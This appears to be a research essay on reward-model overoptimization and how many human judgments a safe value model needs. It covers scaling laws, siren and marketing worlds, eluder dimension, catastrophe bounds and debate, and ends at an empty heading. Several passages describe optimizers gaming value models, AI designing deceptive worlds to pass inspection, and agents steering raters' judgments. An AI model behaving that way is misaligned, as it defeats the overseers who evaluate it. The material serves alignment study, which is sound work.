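Researchers had often seen overoptimization before 2022, when Gao and colleagues set out to measure carefully how true value changes as an optimizer pushes predicted value up. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they replaced human raters with a value model of six billion parameters and treated its scores as the true values. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of chatbot responses and set aside 10% for testing. They trained smaller value models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest and optimized a language model against each one.

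True value first rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the curves closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d(\alpha-\beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in true value, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each value model. The first term is the improvement and the second is the damage from overoptimization.

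For best-of-$N$ selection, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls back to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. The divergence of best-of-$N$ is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is about 2.5 for $N = 32$ and 10 for $N = 60{,}000$. So if a value model gave its best results at best-of-32, the gain would be gone by best-of-60,000. For reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak.

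Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$N$ formula using results up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $N = 60{,}000$. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate value model.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, value models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons raised true value and reduced overoptimization, and larger value models generally improved faster. Training four times on the same comparisons did not change true value, but training once on four times as many raised it substantially. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the number of comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) takes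 up that question.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true value mainly to responses unlike the training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the value model may learn that longer is better without limit. Independent bell-curve errors alone can't explain the fall, because a higher score would then always mean a better future. The million-futures example shows a similar fall because it mixes reliable predictions with unreliable ones.

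We can also use this explanation to estimate how much on-policy queries could help. If the team retrains the value model $k$ times at equal distances along the way, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same each time, the final true value rises by $\beta d \log k$. Ten rounds would add about $2.3\,\beta d$. Gao and colleagues derived this from their formula but didn't test it, and they expect it to fail for very large $k$.

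The experiments used simulated raters that were always consistent and language models that were too weak to manipulate a value model deliberately. Both limitations matter for judging futures. Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may not hold for systems that can do this kind of manipulation.

### Low error on the judged futures

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that value models with the same error on test comparisons are equally robust to optimization, whatever their size and amount of training data. If this holds, a designer might be able to use a model's test error to predict how much optimization it can withstand.

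Low average error on the training distribution doesn't generally guarantee a good policy. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that regret, which is how much worse the optimizer's policy is than the best one, is low if that error is low enough. But for any fixed average error above zero, some training distributions allow a value model to have that error and still lead an optimizer to a very bad policy. Penalizing divergence from a reference policy doesn't remove the problem.

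A value model can have a low average error and still badly overrate the future an optimizer picks. Suppose one judged future in 10,000 is a doll district, and the model overrates it by ten points but is right about everything else. Its average error is only 0.001 points, but the optimizer builds the doll district. If queries were spread evenly over the toy space of 3.5 billion futures, the average error would have to be below three billionths of a point to rule out a ten-point mistake about any single future.

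A value model that has worked well with one optimizer may also fail with another. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues found that value models trained alongside one policy can fail when reused to train a new policy from scratch. The new policy may pass through situations that nobody judged because the old policy never reached them.

### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

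The calculations above assume that raters judge correctly, but an optimizer can also exploit the raters' mistakes. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, Stuart Armstrong (2014) imagines a hostile superintelligent AI that can act only by designing future worlds for people to inspect. If people approve of a world, it comes about. The AI would design a siren world, which looks irresistibly attractive but hides something terrible. A whole future is far more complicated than any inspection of it, so there is plenty of room to hide things.

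The argument doesn't require a hostile AI. If siren worlds are possible, a search through all possible worlds for the one that best passes inspection could find a siren world that nobody designed.

Such a search could also find what Armstrong calls a marketing world, where everything serves to impress the inspector, though nothing is there to do harm. He compares a world of happy, independent people with a world of human-like puppets. If an inspector can't tell them apart, the puppets will score higher on any measure of apparent happiness. Their controller can make them display as much happiness as the measure rewards, while people who are really happy don't spend their time proving it to an observer.

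More queries don't help against marketing worlds, because raters approve of those worlds. Adding checks doesn't help much either, because the search then selects a world that passes the value model, the automatic checks and the human inspector.

The million-futures example also applies to raters' errors. Suppose people have judged every future, the value model copies their judgments perfectly, and those judgments have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-rated future then scores 6.9, but its true value is 3.4. Averaging several raters' judgments removes only the errors they don't share, and people may well share a bias toward beautifully presented futures. By Arbuzov's formula, if the biases of twelve raters have a correlation of 0.9, averaging their judgments reduces bias only as much as averaging those of 1.1 independent raters would.

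An optimizer that acts while raters are still judging could also influence their judgments. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, show that such an agent may steer the learning toward a value function that is easier to satisfy. They call a learning process unriggable if the agent can't do this.

### Searching less

Armstrong's remedies all limit the search. One, satisficing, sets a standard for an acceptable world and picks at random among the worlds that meet it. Marketing worlds score highest but are rare, so a random pick would probably avoid them. A commenter suggested taking the first acceptable world the search finds, which Armstrong thought better than his own idea of taking the best of a fixed number of worlds.

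The million-futures example supports satisficing, as long as the standard isn't too high. A random pick among the futures predicted above 4 is worth 1.7 on average, compared with 1.2 for the future with the highest prediction. A random pick among those predicted above 8 is worth only 0.9, because nearly all of them are unjudged. The designer therefore needs to know roughly where the predictions stop being reliable.

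Searching fewer worlds involves a similar trade-off. In the comments, Armstrong supposes that one world in $10^{100}$ is acceptable and one in $10^{120}$ is a siren or marketing world. A random search through $10^{102}$ worlds would then find about a hundred acceptable ones and have a $10^{-18}$ chance of including a bad one. But these rates are made up, and nobody knows the real ones. A search of only a thousand random worlds would almost certainly find neither a siren world nor a good one.

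The most practical proposal is to search only worlds that follow from real decisions. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions give $2^{25}$, or about 33 million, possible futures. With so few, a marketing world is unlikely to be among them, and if the decisions are important, some of the futures should be good. Armstrong adds the crucial condition that none of the decisions may switch on an AI that is trying to pass the inspection.

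One commenter argued that this condition is hard to meet. Suppose a decision is whether to buy shares in a small AI company, and the money would let the company build an AI that cares only about making paperclips. That AI has a reason to make its future look good to the inspector, because otherwise it will never exist. Another commenter pointed out that people are more likely to build an AI with slightly wrong values than one with exactly the right values. Worlds that look good but aren't would then be common among the realistic futures, and a random pick among acceptable ones would no longer avoid them.

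The equivalent in reinforcement learning is to stop optimizing early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* finds that optimizing an imperfect value function past a critical point often lowers true performance, and proposes a stopping rule that provably avoids this drop.

But a limited search misses much better futures. In the million-futures example, the best limited search gets about 1.7, while choosing the best judged future gets 3.4. If the designer knows which futures are unjudged, excluding them or scoring them pessimistically is better than searching less everywhere.

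### Whether good futures are easier to find than fakes

Several commenters doubted that the top-scoring world would be bad. One argued that the things people value are correlated. An engineer who optimizes a car for speed and efficiency but forgets aerodynamics won't get a car shaped like a brick. Similarly, a society optimized for freedom, education and equality would probably have little crime, even if nobody mentioned crime. Armstrong replied that with limited resources, the world with the most of one thing may have none of another, and that optimizing for appearances would sacrifice real liberty whenever that made the world look freer.

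The car analogy works well when the optimizer maximizes real speed, because a car needs the right shape to go fast, but poorly when the optimizer maximizes a rater's impression of speed.

Another commenter argued that a siren is more complicated than a friendly world, since it requires both an understanding of people's values and a plan to deceive them. That may well make sirens rarer. But as Armstrong answered, they are a threat because they score so high, and rarity doesn't protect against a search that always picks the top scorer.

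How much the rarity of fakes matters therefore depends on how the optimizer chooses. Suppose raters can only label a future acceptable or unacceptable, and the value model gives every acceptable future the same score. If 10,000 good futures and ten fakes all get that score, a random pick among them is a fake about one time in a thousand. If the scores instead have no upper limit and one fake scores slightly higher than all the good futures, the optimizer picks that fake every time. So the view that good futures are more common than fakes is a strong argument for satisficing but a weak one for trusting the top scorer.

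A third objection was that the future an imperfect measure scores highest need not be bad, and should be better than a random acceptable world if the measure tracks real value at all. The million-futures example partly supports this, because with independent errors the top-scoring future is always better than an average one. But it can still be worse than what a less thorough search would have found, and it can be terrible if the errors are largest for the worst futures.

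Paul Christiano, whose earlier proposal had partly prompted the post, asked why anyone would run a more powerful search than they can evaluate. Armstrong answered that a powerful search requires only a powerful AI, while reliable evaluation requires solving the problem of values first. Armstrong describes the danger fairly, but developers can still limit the search until they can reliably evaluate what it finds.

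The best evidence for optimism is that learned models often extrapolate well. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, $\beta$ fell steadily as value models grew, so larger ones were less prone to overoptimization. A larger language model didn't exploit the value model more than a smaller one did. Most of the responses that Bukharin and colleagues got by over-optimizing against a value model were still good. But their trained attacker usually succeeded even against a value model with 340 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't remove the errors that a strong search can find.

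Extrapolation doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Suppose raters have judged only 1% of the million futures, which is closer to the real situation. Choosing only among those 10,000 gives a true value of 2.7. Choosing among all million gives 3.4 if the value model is as accurate on unjudged futures as on judged ones, but only 1.5 if its errors on unjudged futures have a standard deviation of 3. The two strategies do equally well when that standard deviation is about 1.5. If it is smaller, a designer who excludes every unjudged future ends up with a less valuable choice.

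One commenter suggested measuring how much goes wrong by giving the search only half of the things people care about and seeing how often its top choices satisfy the other half. A designer could do this with a value model today, for example by training it on judgments that ignore consent and wildlife and then checking what the optimizer does to both. If the hidden half usually turns out well, that is evidence that futures chosen for some values tend to satisfy others too. But the test can only hide values that someone has thought to list, and the raters checking the results could still be fooled.

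## How many queries would be enough

The number of queries a designer needs depends mostly on how much a judgment of one future reveals about the others. If it reveals nothing, raters have to judge every future that an optimizer might choose. If value is a weighted sum of known features, a few dozen judgments can determine the value of billions of futures.

### Smooth values and weighted sums

A weak assumption is that similar futures have similar values. Suppose each of $d$ features runs from 0 to 1, and the distance between two futures is their largest difference on any one feature. If value changes by at most $L$ points per unit of distance, a future within $\varepsilon/L$ of a judged one differs from it by at most $\varepsilon$ points. The designer can therefore divide the space into cells of width $2\varepsilon/L$ and have raters score the future at the center of each. The number of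 cells is

$$\left(\frac{L}{2\varepsilon}\right)^d$$

A smaller set of queries cannot guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$, because at least one cell would contain no judged future. Even if every judged future scored zero, the value at the middle of that cell could be anywhere from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$.

Suppose value can change by 10 points across the range of a feature, and an error of 1 point is acceptable. Covering one feature then takes 5 queries, covering three takes 125, and covering twenty takes about 95 trillion. With twenty features, halving the acceptable error multiplies the number of queries by about a million.

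Stronger assumptions reduce the number enormously. Leaving out the baseline, an additive value function for the toy space has only 40 effects to learn. The number grows with the size of the combinations that can matter:

| What can affect value | Effects to learn | Time at one exact score a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Single features | 40 | 40 minutes |
| Pairs as well | 800 | 13 hours |
| Triples as well | 9,920 | 165 hours |
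| Combinations of four as well | 87,440 | 9 working months |
| Combinations of any size | 3,486,784,400 | 29,000 working years |

A choice between two futures provides at most one bit of information, so placing each of 40 effects on a scale with 100 levels takes at least 266 choices, even if raters never make mistakes.

The designer also has to know which row applies. Large combinations take many queries to learn, and they are also hard to notice because each one is rare. A particular combination of four levels occurs in one random future out of 81, so 300 random futures would include about four examples. A particular combination of ten levels occurs in one out of 59,049.

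The designer can count candidate value functions instead of futures. Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration*, consider functions with $d$ parameters between 0 and 1, where predictions change by at most $L$ per unit of change in the parameters. A list of $(1+L/\varepsilon)^d$ functions is enough to approximate every candidate to within $\varepsilon$. The size of the smallest such list is the covering number of the set of functions.

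With the same numbers as before, the list has about $7\times10^{20}$ functions, which is even more than the 95 trillion futures. If each answer ruled out half of the remaining functions, 70 answers would leave only one. But questions that split the remaining functions in half may not exist.

### How long a value function can keep surprising

Russo and Van Roy give an example where predicting well takes far fewer queries than finding the best option. One of $n$ options is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. A learner that predicts 0 for everything is nearly always right without making any queries. But finding the valuable option takes about $n/2$ tries on average, because each failure rules out only one candidate. The same is true of finding the one terrible future among a million acceptable ones.

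They introduced the eluder dimension to measure this kind of difficulty. The name comes from the example of a politician who wants to hide her position from reporters, but whose every answer must tell them something they could not have worked out from her earlier ones. The eluder dimension is roughly the number of answers she can give before they know her position.

More exactly, a future $x$ is $\varepsilon$-independent of judged futures $x_1,\dots,x_k$ if two candidate value functions $f$ and $g$ nearly agree on the judged ones but not on $x$:

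$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(f(x_i)-g(x_i)\big)^2}\le\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x)-g(x)>\varepsilon$$

The $\varepsilon$-eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every future is independent of all the earlier ones, at some fixed scale of $\varepsilon$ or more. If raters give exact scores, the plausible values of the next future can span more than $\varepsilon$ at most this many times, whatever order the futures come in. The limit is higher if the scores are noisy.

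For weighted sums, the dimension is small. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* gives an explicit upper limit, which for feature lists of length at most 1 (the length being the square root of the sum of squares) is

$$3d\,\frac{e}{e-1}\,\ln\!\left(3+3\left(\frac{2S}{\varepsilon}\right)^2\right)+1$$

Here $S$ is the maximum length of the weight vector. With $S=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) gives a limit of about 2,200 surprises for 40 effects and 44,000 for 800.

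A small change to the function removes this guarantee. A ReLU neuron, a standard component of neural networks, computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, proved that the eluder dimension of a single such neuron is at least

$$\left(\frac{R}{4\varepsilon}\right)^{d/2}$$

where $R$ limits the size of its weights. With 40 features, $R=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is about $9\times10^{27}$.

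The proof uses neurons that output zero except in a narrow cone of directions. A space with many dimensions can hold a huge number of these cones without overlap. Learning that a neuron outputs zero in one cone doesn't show whether it outputs zero in the others. A value model could have a blind spot of this shape if value is ordinary almost everywhere and differs only when many features combine in a particular way.

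This is a worst case, though. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) points out that the eluder dimension can be too pessimistic, and that a different algorithm does better on this class of functions. A function can also be easy to learn without resembling a weighted sum. Li, Foster and colleagues give the example of functions that depend on whether an odd or even number of certain features is present. The eluder dimension of these functions is at most the number of features.

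Choosing the order of the queries well can also greatly reduce how many are needed. Suppose people accept surveillance up to one of 1,000 levels and object to anything beyond it. If a designer asks about the levels one at a time from the lowest, raters might start to object at any of them, so finding the limit can take 1,000 queries. Starting in the middle and halving the remaining range each time takes only ten.

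The star number measures the difficulty that remains however well the queries are ordered. It is the size of the largest set of futures such that, for each future in the set, some candidate function disagrees with the true one on that future and no other in the set. The star number is at most 2 for the surveillance example, but close to $n$ when one option among $n$ is different. According to Li, Foster and colleagues, it closely determines how many labels active learning needs in the worst case. Choosing queries well therefore saves many labels when each answer rules out many candidates, but very few when terrible futures are isolated exceptions.

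### Learning without guessing

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, defined a standard much like the guarantee that Taylor and colleagues later asked for. They call it KWIK learning:

1. An adversary picks the true function from a known set of candidates, and then picks inputs one at a time.
2. For each input, the learner either gives an answer within $\varepsilon$ of the truth or outputs "I don't know."
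3. If it outputs "I don't know," it sees the correct answer, possibly with noise.
4. A single wrong answer makes the whole run a failure. The chance of failure must be at most $\delta$, and the number of "I don't know" outputs must stay below a fixed limit.

Because the adversary can pick any input, the guarantee still holds when an optimizer goes looking for strange futures.

In one of their examples, a bar has $n$ regular customers. One of them starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain other customer is there to keep the peace. A learner that memorizes the outcome for every possible group may need $2^n$ answers, or about a million for 20 customers. A learner that knows the rule, but not which customers fill the two roles, has only 380 pairs of fighter and peacekeeper to consider. When the remaining pairs predict different outcomes, it outputs "I don't know" and learns the outcome.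 Each answer rules out at least one pair, so it needs at most 379 answers.

A weighted sum of $d$ features takes at most $d$ exact answers. With noisy answers, the limit they cite grows roughly like $d^3/\varepsilon^4$, so halving the acceptable error multiplies it by 16. Even a single quantity takes many noisy answers. They calculate that estimating a probability to within $\varepsilon$ takes

$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

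observations. To be 95% sure of the share of people who prefer one future to another, a designer needs 185 answers for a margin of ten percentage points and 18,445 for a margin of one.

Some simple rules take a huge number of answers to learn without ever guessing. Suppose a medical experiment is acceptable only if it meets every condition on an unknown list drawn from 60 possible conditions. A KWIK learner may need on the order of $2^{30}$ answers, or about a billion, while a learner that is allowed mistakes needs at most 61 corrections. The second learner can start by rejecting any experiment that fails any of the 60 conditions, then drop a condition whenever a rater approves an experiment that fails it.

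This learner makes mistakes only by rejecting acceptable experiments. If wrongly approving a future is much worse than wrongly rejecting one, the designer may not need the full KWIK guarantee. But somebody still has to find the mistakes by looking through the rejected experiments, of which there could be a great many.

As with other methods that rule out candidates, these guarantees hold only if the true function is among them.

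### The most that a set of comparisons can gain

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias fix the number of comparisons and calculate the most an optimizer could gain from them. They assume that the true values of all futures are independent draws from a bell curve with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each future is available with probability $p$ when the system has to choose. The designer picks $M$ pairs in advance, without knowing the futures' values or which of them will be available.

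The limit follows in five steps:

1. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different futures. A future in none of them is worth $\mu$ on average, whatever raters answered, so choosing it gains nothing on average.
2. Let $Z$ be how far the best available judged future exceeds $\mu$, or zero if none does. The average gain can't exceed the average of $Z$.
3. For any positive number $t$, $e^{tZ}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of $e^{t(V_i-\mu)}$ over the available judged futures, where $V_i$ is the value of future $i$. There are at most $2pM$ of these on average, and each term averages $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. The average of $e^{tZ}$ is therefore at most $(1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$.
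4. Since $e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]}\le\mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}]$, taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives
$$\mathbb{E}[Z]\le\frac{\log(1+2pM)}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$
5. The right side is smallest when $t=\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

The optimizer's KL divergence $K$ from a reference policy imposes a similar limit. If the reference policy chooses without knowing the values, it gains nothing. A standard inequality then limits the gain of a policy at divergence $K$ to $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$, which is $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ at its smallest. Both limits apply, so

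$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

If every future is available ($p=1$), this gives:

| Comparisons | Largest possible gain | Divergence needed to allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9σ | 7.6 |
| 10,000 | 4.5σ | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4σ | 14.5 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 6.5σ | 21.4 |

Doubling the limit for a thousand comparisons would take about eight trillion comparisons. If only 1% of futures are available for a given choice, the limit for a thousand comparisons falls to 2.5σ.

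The table also suggests how hard to optimize. Beyond the divergence in the last column, the comparisons don't support any further gain, and the optimizer has more room to exploit errors. For a thousand comparisons, that limit is about best-of-5,400 selection.

Aouad and colleagues show that a designer can get reasonably close to the limit by comparing every pair within a small set. A thousand comparisons are enough for 44 futures, the best of which is worth about 2.2σ on average. A designer who can choose each pair after seeing the earlier answers could run a knockout tournament instead. If raters make no mistakes, 1,000 comparisons find the best of 1,001 futures, which is worth about 3.2σ, much more than 2.2σ but still below 3.9σ.

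A test of the predicted curve used a 70-billion-parameter value model in place of people. This model labeled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of chatbot responses, and value models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on the labels. Each trained model was then evaluated to find the best-of-$N$ setting with the highest true gain. For the smallest model size, a curve proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$.

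The evidence for the square root is weaker. A curve proportional to $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest model, and did slightly better when the labels were noisy. The square root fit significantly better only for the two larger models.

A good fit also doesn't confirm the explanation. The researchers tested the value models on new prompts whose responses had never appeared in a comparison. If values were independent, the gain on those prompts would have been zero. The value models did well because they generalized, which the theory represents only through $p$.

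Generalization can make the limit irrelevant. In the toy space with levels worth −1, 0 and 1, the best future is worth 20 points, or 5.5σ above average. If value is additive, exact scores for the 81 futures in the orthogonal array are enough to identify it. If each future's value is independent of the others, even a million comparisons can't produce as large a gain.

### The information in a safe objective

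In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study how much information about people's values an objective must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximize it. A consequentialist objective scores outcomes and ignores the actions that led to them. In their model, the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns what its environment makes possible.

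A robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random objective might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. The paper calls performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$, set between the performance of these two robots.

Their main theorem assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that these values are unrelated to which outcomes the agent can bring about. If an agent that maximizes the objective $\hat r$ performs at least as well as $V^\dagger$, then the information that $\hat r$ contains about the true values $r^*$ is at least

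$$I(r^*;\hat r)\ge\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\;D_{KL}\Big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\Big\|\,\text{Bern}\big(\overline V+\tfrac{\overline\sigma}{2}\big)\Big)$$

$\text{Bern}(q)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $q$. $\overline V$ and $\overline\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of true value when an agent maximizes the best objective that contains no information about values. Each outcome has a highest achievable probability in each possible environment. $p_{\text{att}}$ is the average of that probability over the environments, for the outcome where this average is highest.

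Suppose $V^\dagger$ is 0.5 and $\overline V+\overline\sigma/2$ is 0.001. The divergence is then about 4 bits. If $p_{\text{att}}$ is one in a million, a safe objective needs at least 4 million bits. A comparison provides at most one bit, so at least 4 million comparisons are needed, which would take more than 300 working years at ten minutes each.

A simplified case explains the factor $1/p_{\text{att}}$. Suppose the outcomes are divided at random into a million groups, and only one group will turn out to be possible. The designer doesn't know which one, so in most groups, the outcome that scores highest under the objective has to be safe. If that takes about 4 bits per group, it takes about 4 million bits for all of them.

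Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that runs an energy grid's software. An outcome here is a complete record of future requests, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify. They suggest a safe objective would have to cover millions or billions of such records.

This estimate depends heavily on how well judgments generalize. The researchers extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into known groups of equal value, where $p_{\text{att}}$ becomes the chance of reaching a group. They argue that grouping hardly helps, assuming that all outcomes in a group are possible whenever one of them is.

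That seems wrong for broad groups such as "the town gets a free clinic", which covers countless exact histories. Any one of them is almost always impossible, but a capable agent could nearly always bring about at least one of them. If the chance of reaching that group is 0.9, the minimum falls from 4 million bits to between 4 and 5 bits. The theorem is therefore a strong warning only about objectives whose safe outcomes share no recognizable features.

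### Why limiting capability helps

Marklund and colleagues also prove that an objective with very little information can still be useful to a weaker optimizer. They start by choosing at random among the policies that do best without any knowledge of values or the environment, then shift the probabilities toward policies with higher predicted value, with a penalty on KL divergence. If the starting policies sometimes differ in true value, then for any positive amount of information, some objective and strength of optimization do better than this random choice.

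If $\lambda$ is the strength of optimization, a small push changes true value by approximately

$$\lambda\,\text{Cov}(\text{predicted value},\,\text{true value})$$

where the covariance is over the starting policies. Predictions only have to be right more often than wrong about these fairly harmless policies for the change to be an improvement. A strong push ignores this average and moves toward whichever policy has the highest predicted value. The theorem shows only that a good strength exists. It gives no method for finding it, and the improvement could be tiny.

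In November, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, replaced the thresholds. The upper one is now the baseline value $V^\emptyset$, which is what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. The lower one is the orthogonal value $V^\perp$, the value of a simple course of events unrelated to what people want. Performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic if

$$V\le\eta V^\perp+(1-\eta)V^\emptyset$$

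In the paper's grid example, the baseline is worth about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so performance of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic. The paper illustrates the idea with a Minecraft player who has spent a long time building a city. Filling the world with random blocks would destroy everything the player had built, but would still be better than filling it with things the player hates.

This gives the earlier theorem a clearer practical meaning, since the natural alternative to deploying a risky agent is not deploying it. But it also weakens one of the theorem's assumptions. According to the new paper, the present state of the world reflects what people want, because they have spent a long time improving it. The possible futures depend on the present state, so they also carry information about people's values.

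### What pretraining already supplies

Four million bits would be a lot to collect from raters but is very little compared with the text that language models learn from. Information from any source counts toward the theorem's total, so pretraining could supply most of what a safe objective needs, and raters would only have to provide the rest.

The limit from Aouad and colleagues can be adapted to show how much pretraining might help. Suppose a pretrained model's predictions have a correlation of 0.8 with true value, and both follow bell curves. Picking the highest prediction among a million futures then gains about 3.9σ before any comparisons, which equals the limit for a thousand comparisons without pretraining. The value the model can't predict has a standard deviation of 0.6σ, so a million comparisons could add at most another 3.2σ.

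However, the correlation has to hold among the futures an optimizer would pick, and a high average correlation doesn't show that it does.

Some human preferences may also be missing from the text because people take them for granted. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* gives the example of oxygen. People need it and the Earth has it, but nobody had to choose to put it there. An agent might learn such preferences from the state of the world if its objective gives it a reason to.

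### AI raters as extra budget

A designer who can't pay for a million human judgments can use an AI model's judgments instead. These cost little, but they depend on people's values only through the human judgments and text that the model learned from, so they can't contain more information about those values than those sources did. Marklund and colleagues prove the corresponding limit for objectives, which is that an objective built from a message of $k$ bits can contain at most $k$ bits of information about the true values.

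AI labels can still be useful. They can transfer knowledge from a large model to a smaller value model, and an AI rater can apply a principle it learned from people to cases those people never considered. It can also process accounts that would take a person hours to read.

The value of the extra labels depends on how closely the AI rater agrees with people. Suppose its scores correlate with human values at 0.8, and both follow bell curves as before. An optimizer that reaches the limit of 5.4σ for a million comparisons on the AI rater's scale then gains only 4.3σ on the human scale, which is also the limit for about 5,400 human comparisons. With a correlation of 0.9, the million AI labels would be worth about 63,000 human ones.

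Improving the AI rater is therefore far more valuable than collecting more of its labels. A designer could have the AI rater label a wide range of futures and have humans check its labels, especially for the highest-scoring futures. Aouad and colleagues did not check their 70-billion-parameter model this way, so their curves show how well an optimizer can score on that model's ratings.

### Debate as selective inspection

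Some futures are too long for a person to read. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge reads only the part they disagree about. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little the judge has to read.

Their main method is cross-examination:

1. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of a calculation that supports her answer.
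2. The other, Bob, either accepts it or points to one step that is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step.

For a calculation with $s$ simple steps, the judge needs $\log_2 s$ bits to read which step Bob picked, and three more to read that step's result and two inputs. A million steps therefore take about 23 bits. There is a proof that a judge can decide a question by reading a number of bits proportional to $\log n$, for an input of length $n$, exactly when the question is in the class PSPACE/poly. Roughly, these are the questions a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, if it also gets some fixed advice for each input length.

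Suppose Alice claims that all 100,000 residents of a planned district are real people who agreed to live there. To refute her, Bob only has to name one who is a doll. The judge can check that entry without reading the other 99,999. This would help with futures that look good because a rater missed one sentence.

The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited ability and that everyone knows the rule that determines the right answer. For human values, that rule is what the designer is trying to learn. Debate can establish that the residents are dolls, but the judge still has to decide what a district of dolls is worth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the effect of such value judgments on the number of queries needed as an open problem. They also leave open whether debates between real language models need as little reading as the theory predicts.

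Some judgments also depend on many facts together. If a plan takes a little freedom from each of 100,000 people, Bob can't point to one entry that makes it unacceptable. Alice and Bob could argue over the total, but only after somebody decides how to add up the losses.

Debate mainly makes each query shorter and more accurate. If it cut the time per judgment from ten minutes to one, the time needed for 1,000 comparisons would be enough for 10,000, which would raise the limit from 3.9σ to 4.5σ. The gain in accuracy could matter more, because debaters can look for flaws in the specific future that an optimizer proposes.

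### Updating the objective

The theorem about catastrophe applies to an objective that never changes. Marklund and colleagues suggest that people could keep correcting the objective as they watch the agent, that the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and that it could learn what people want from its environment.

In the example with a million groups of outcomes, updating reduces the minimum information the designer needs from 4 million bits to 4, because once the agent has found out which group is possible, the designer only needs information about that group. On-policy queries reduce the coverage a designer needs for much the same reason.

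Getting four bits from raters can take far more than four queries. If one outcome in a thousand is safe and raters can only approve or reject outcomes drawn at random, they would need to judge 693 to have an even chance of finding a safe one. At ten minutes each, that would take about 116 hours, which one person could do in a month. Doing the same for every group in advance would take 693 million judgments.

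Raters have to answer a new round of queries whenever the agent becomes able to do something new. One rater could just about keep up if this happened every month, but not every day. The agent also has to wait for the answers before it acts, and must not influence them. Marklund and colleagues leave the question of when continual updating would prevent a catastrophe to future work.

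## Deciding when to stop and how to treat what was not covered

To decide when the value model is good enough to use, a team needs to test it against judgments that weren't used to train it. It isn't enough to stop when no remaining question has an expected value of information above its cost. That value is calculated from the model's own uncertainty, so it is also zero where the model is confidently wrong.

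### Held-out queries and extreme futures

In the most common test, which is also the weakest, the team sets aside some comparisons, trains the value model on the rest, and counts how often the model predicts the winners of the comparisons that were set aside.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured errors that this test misses. They collected responses a language model wrote during reinforcement learning and called a response supported if each word could have come next in the value model's training data. The value model agreed with a simulated rater 75.91% of the time on supported responses, about as often as on its test set, but only 58.10% of the time on unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%.

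Suppose 5% of the held-out responses are unsupported. Overall accuracy is then 75.0%, which looks fine. If optimization raises the unsupported share to 60%, accuracy falls to 65.2%, but the held-out score stays at 75.0%.

A stricter test holds out whole kinds of future. For example, the team could remove every future with imitation people from the training set and test the value model only on those. This shows whether the model extrapolates to a kind of future it has never seen, but only for kinds that somebody thought to remove.

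A stronger test is to have raters inspect the futures that the value model scores highest and lowest, which ReQueST also searched for. Inspecting fifty futures from each end takes about 17 hours at ten minutes per future. The fifty highest may be near-copies, so it helps to group similar futures first and take one from each group.

This test still misses futures that only a stronger optimizer could reach, and futures that look good only because they deceive the rater.

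### A new search that finds nothing

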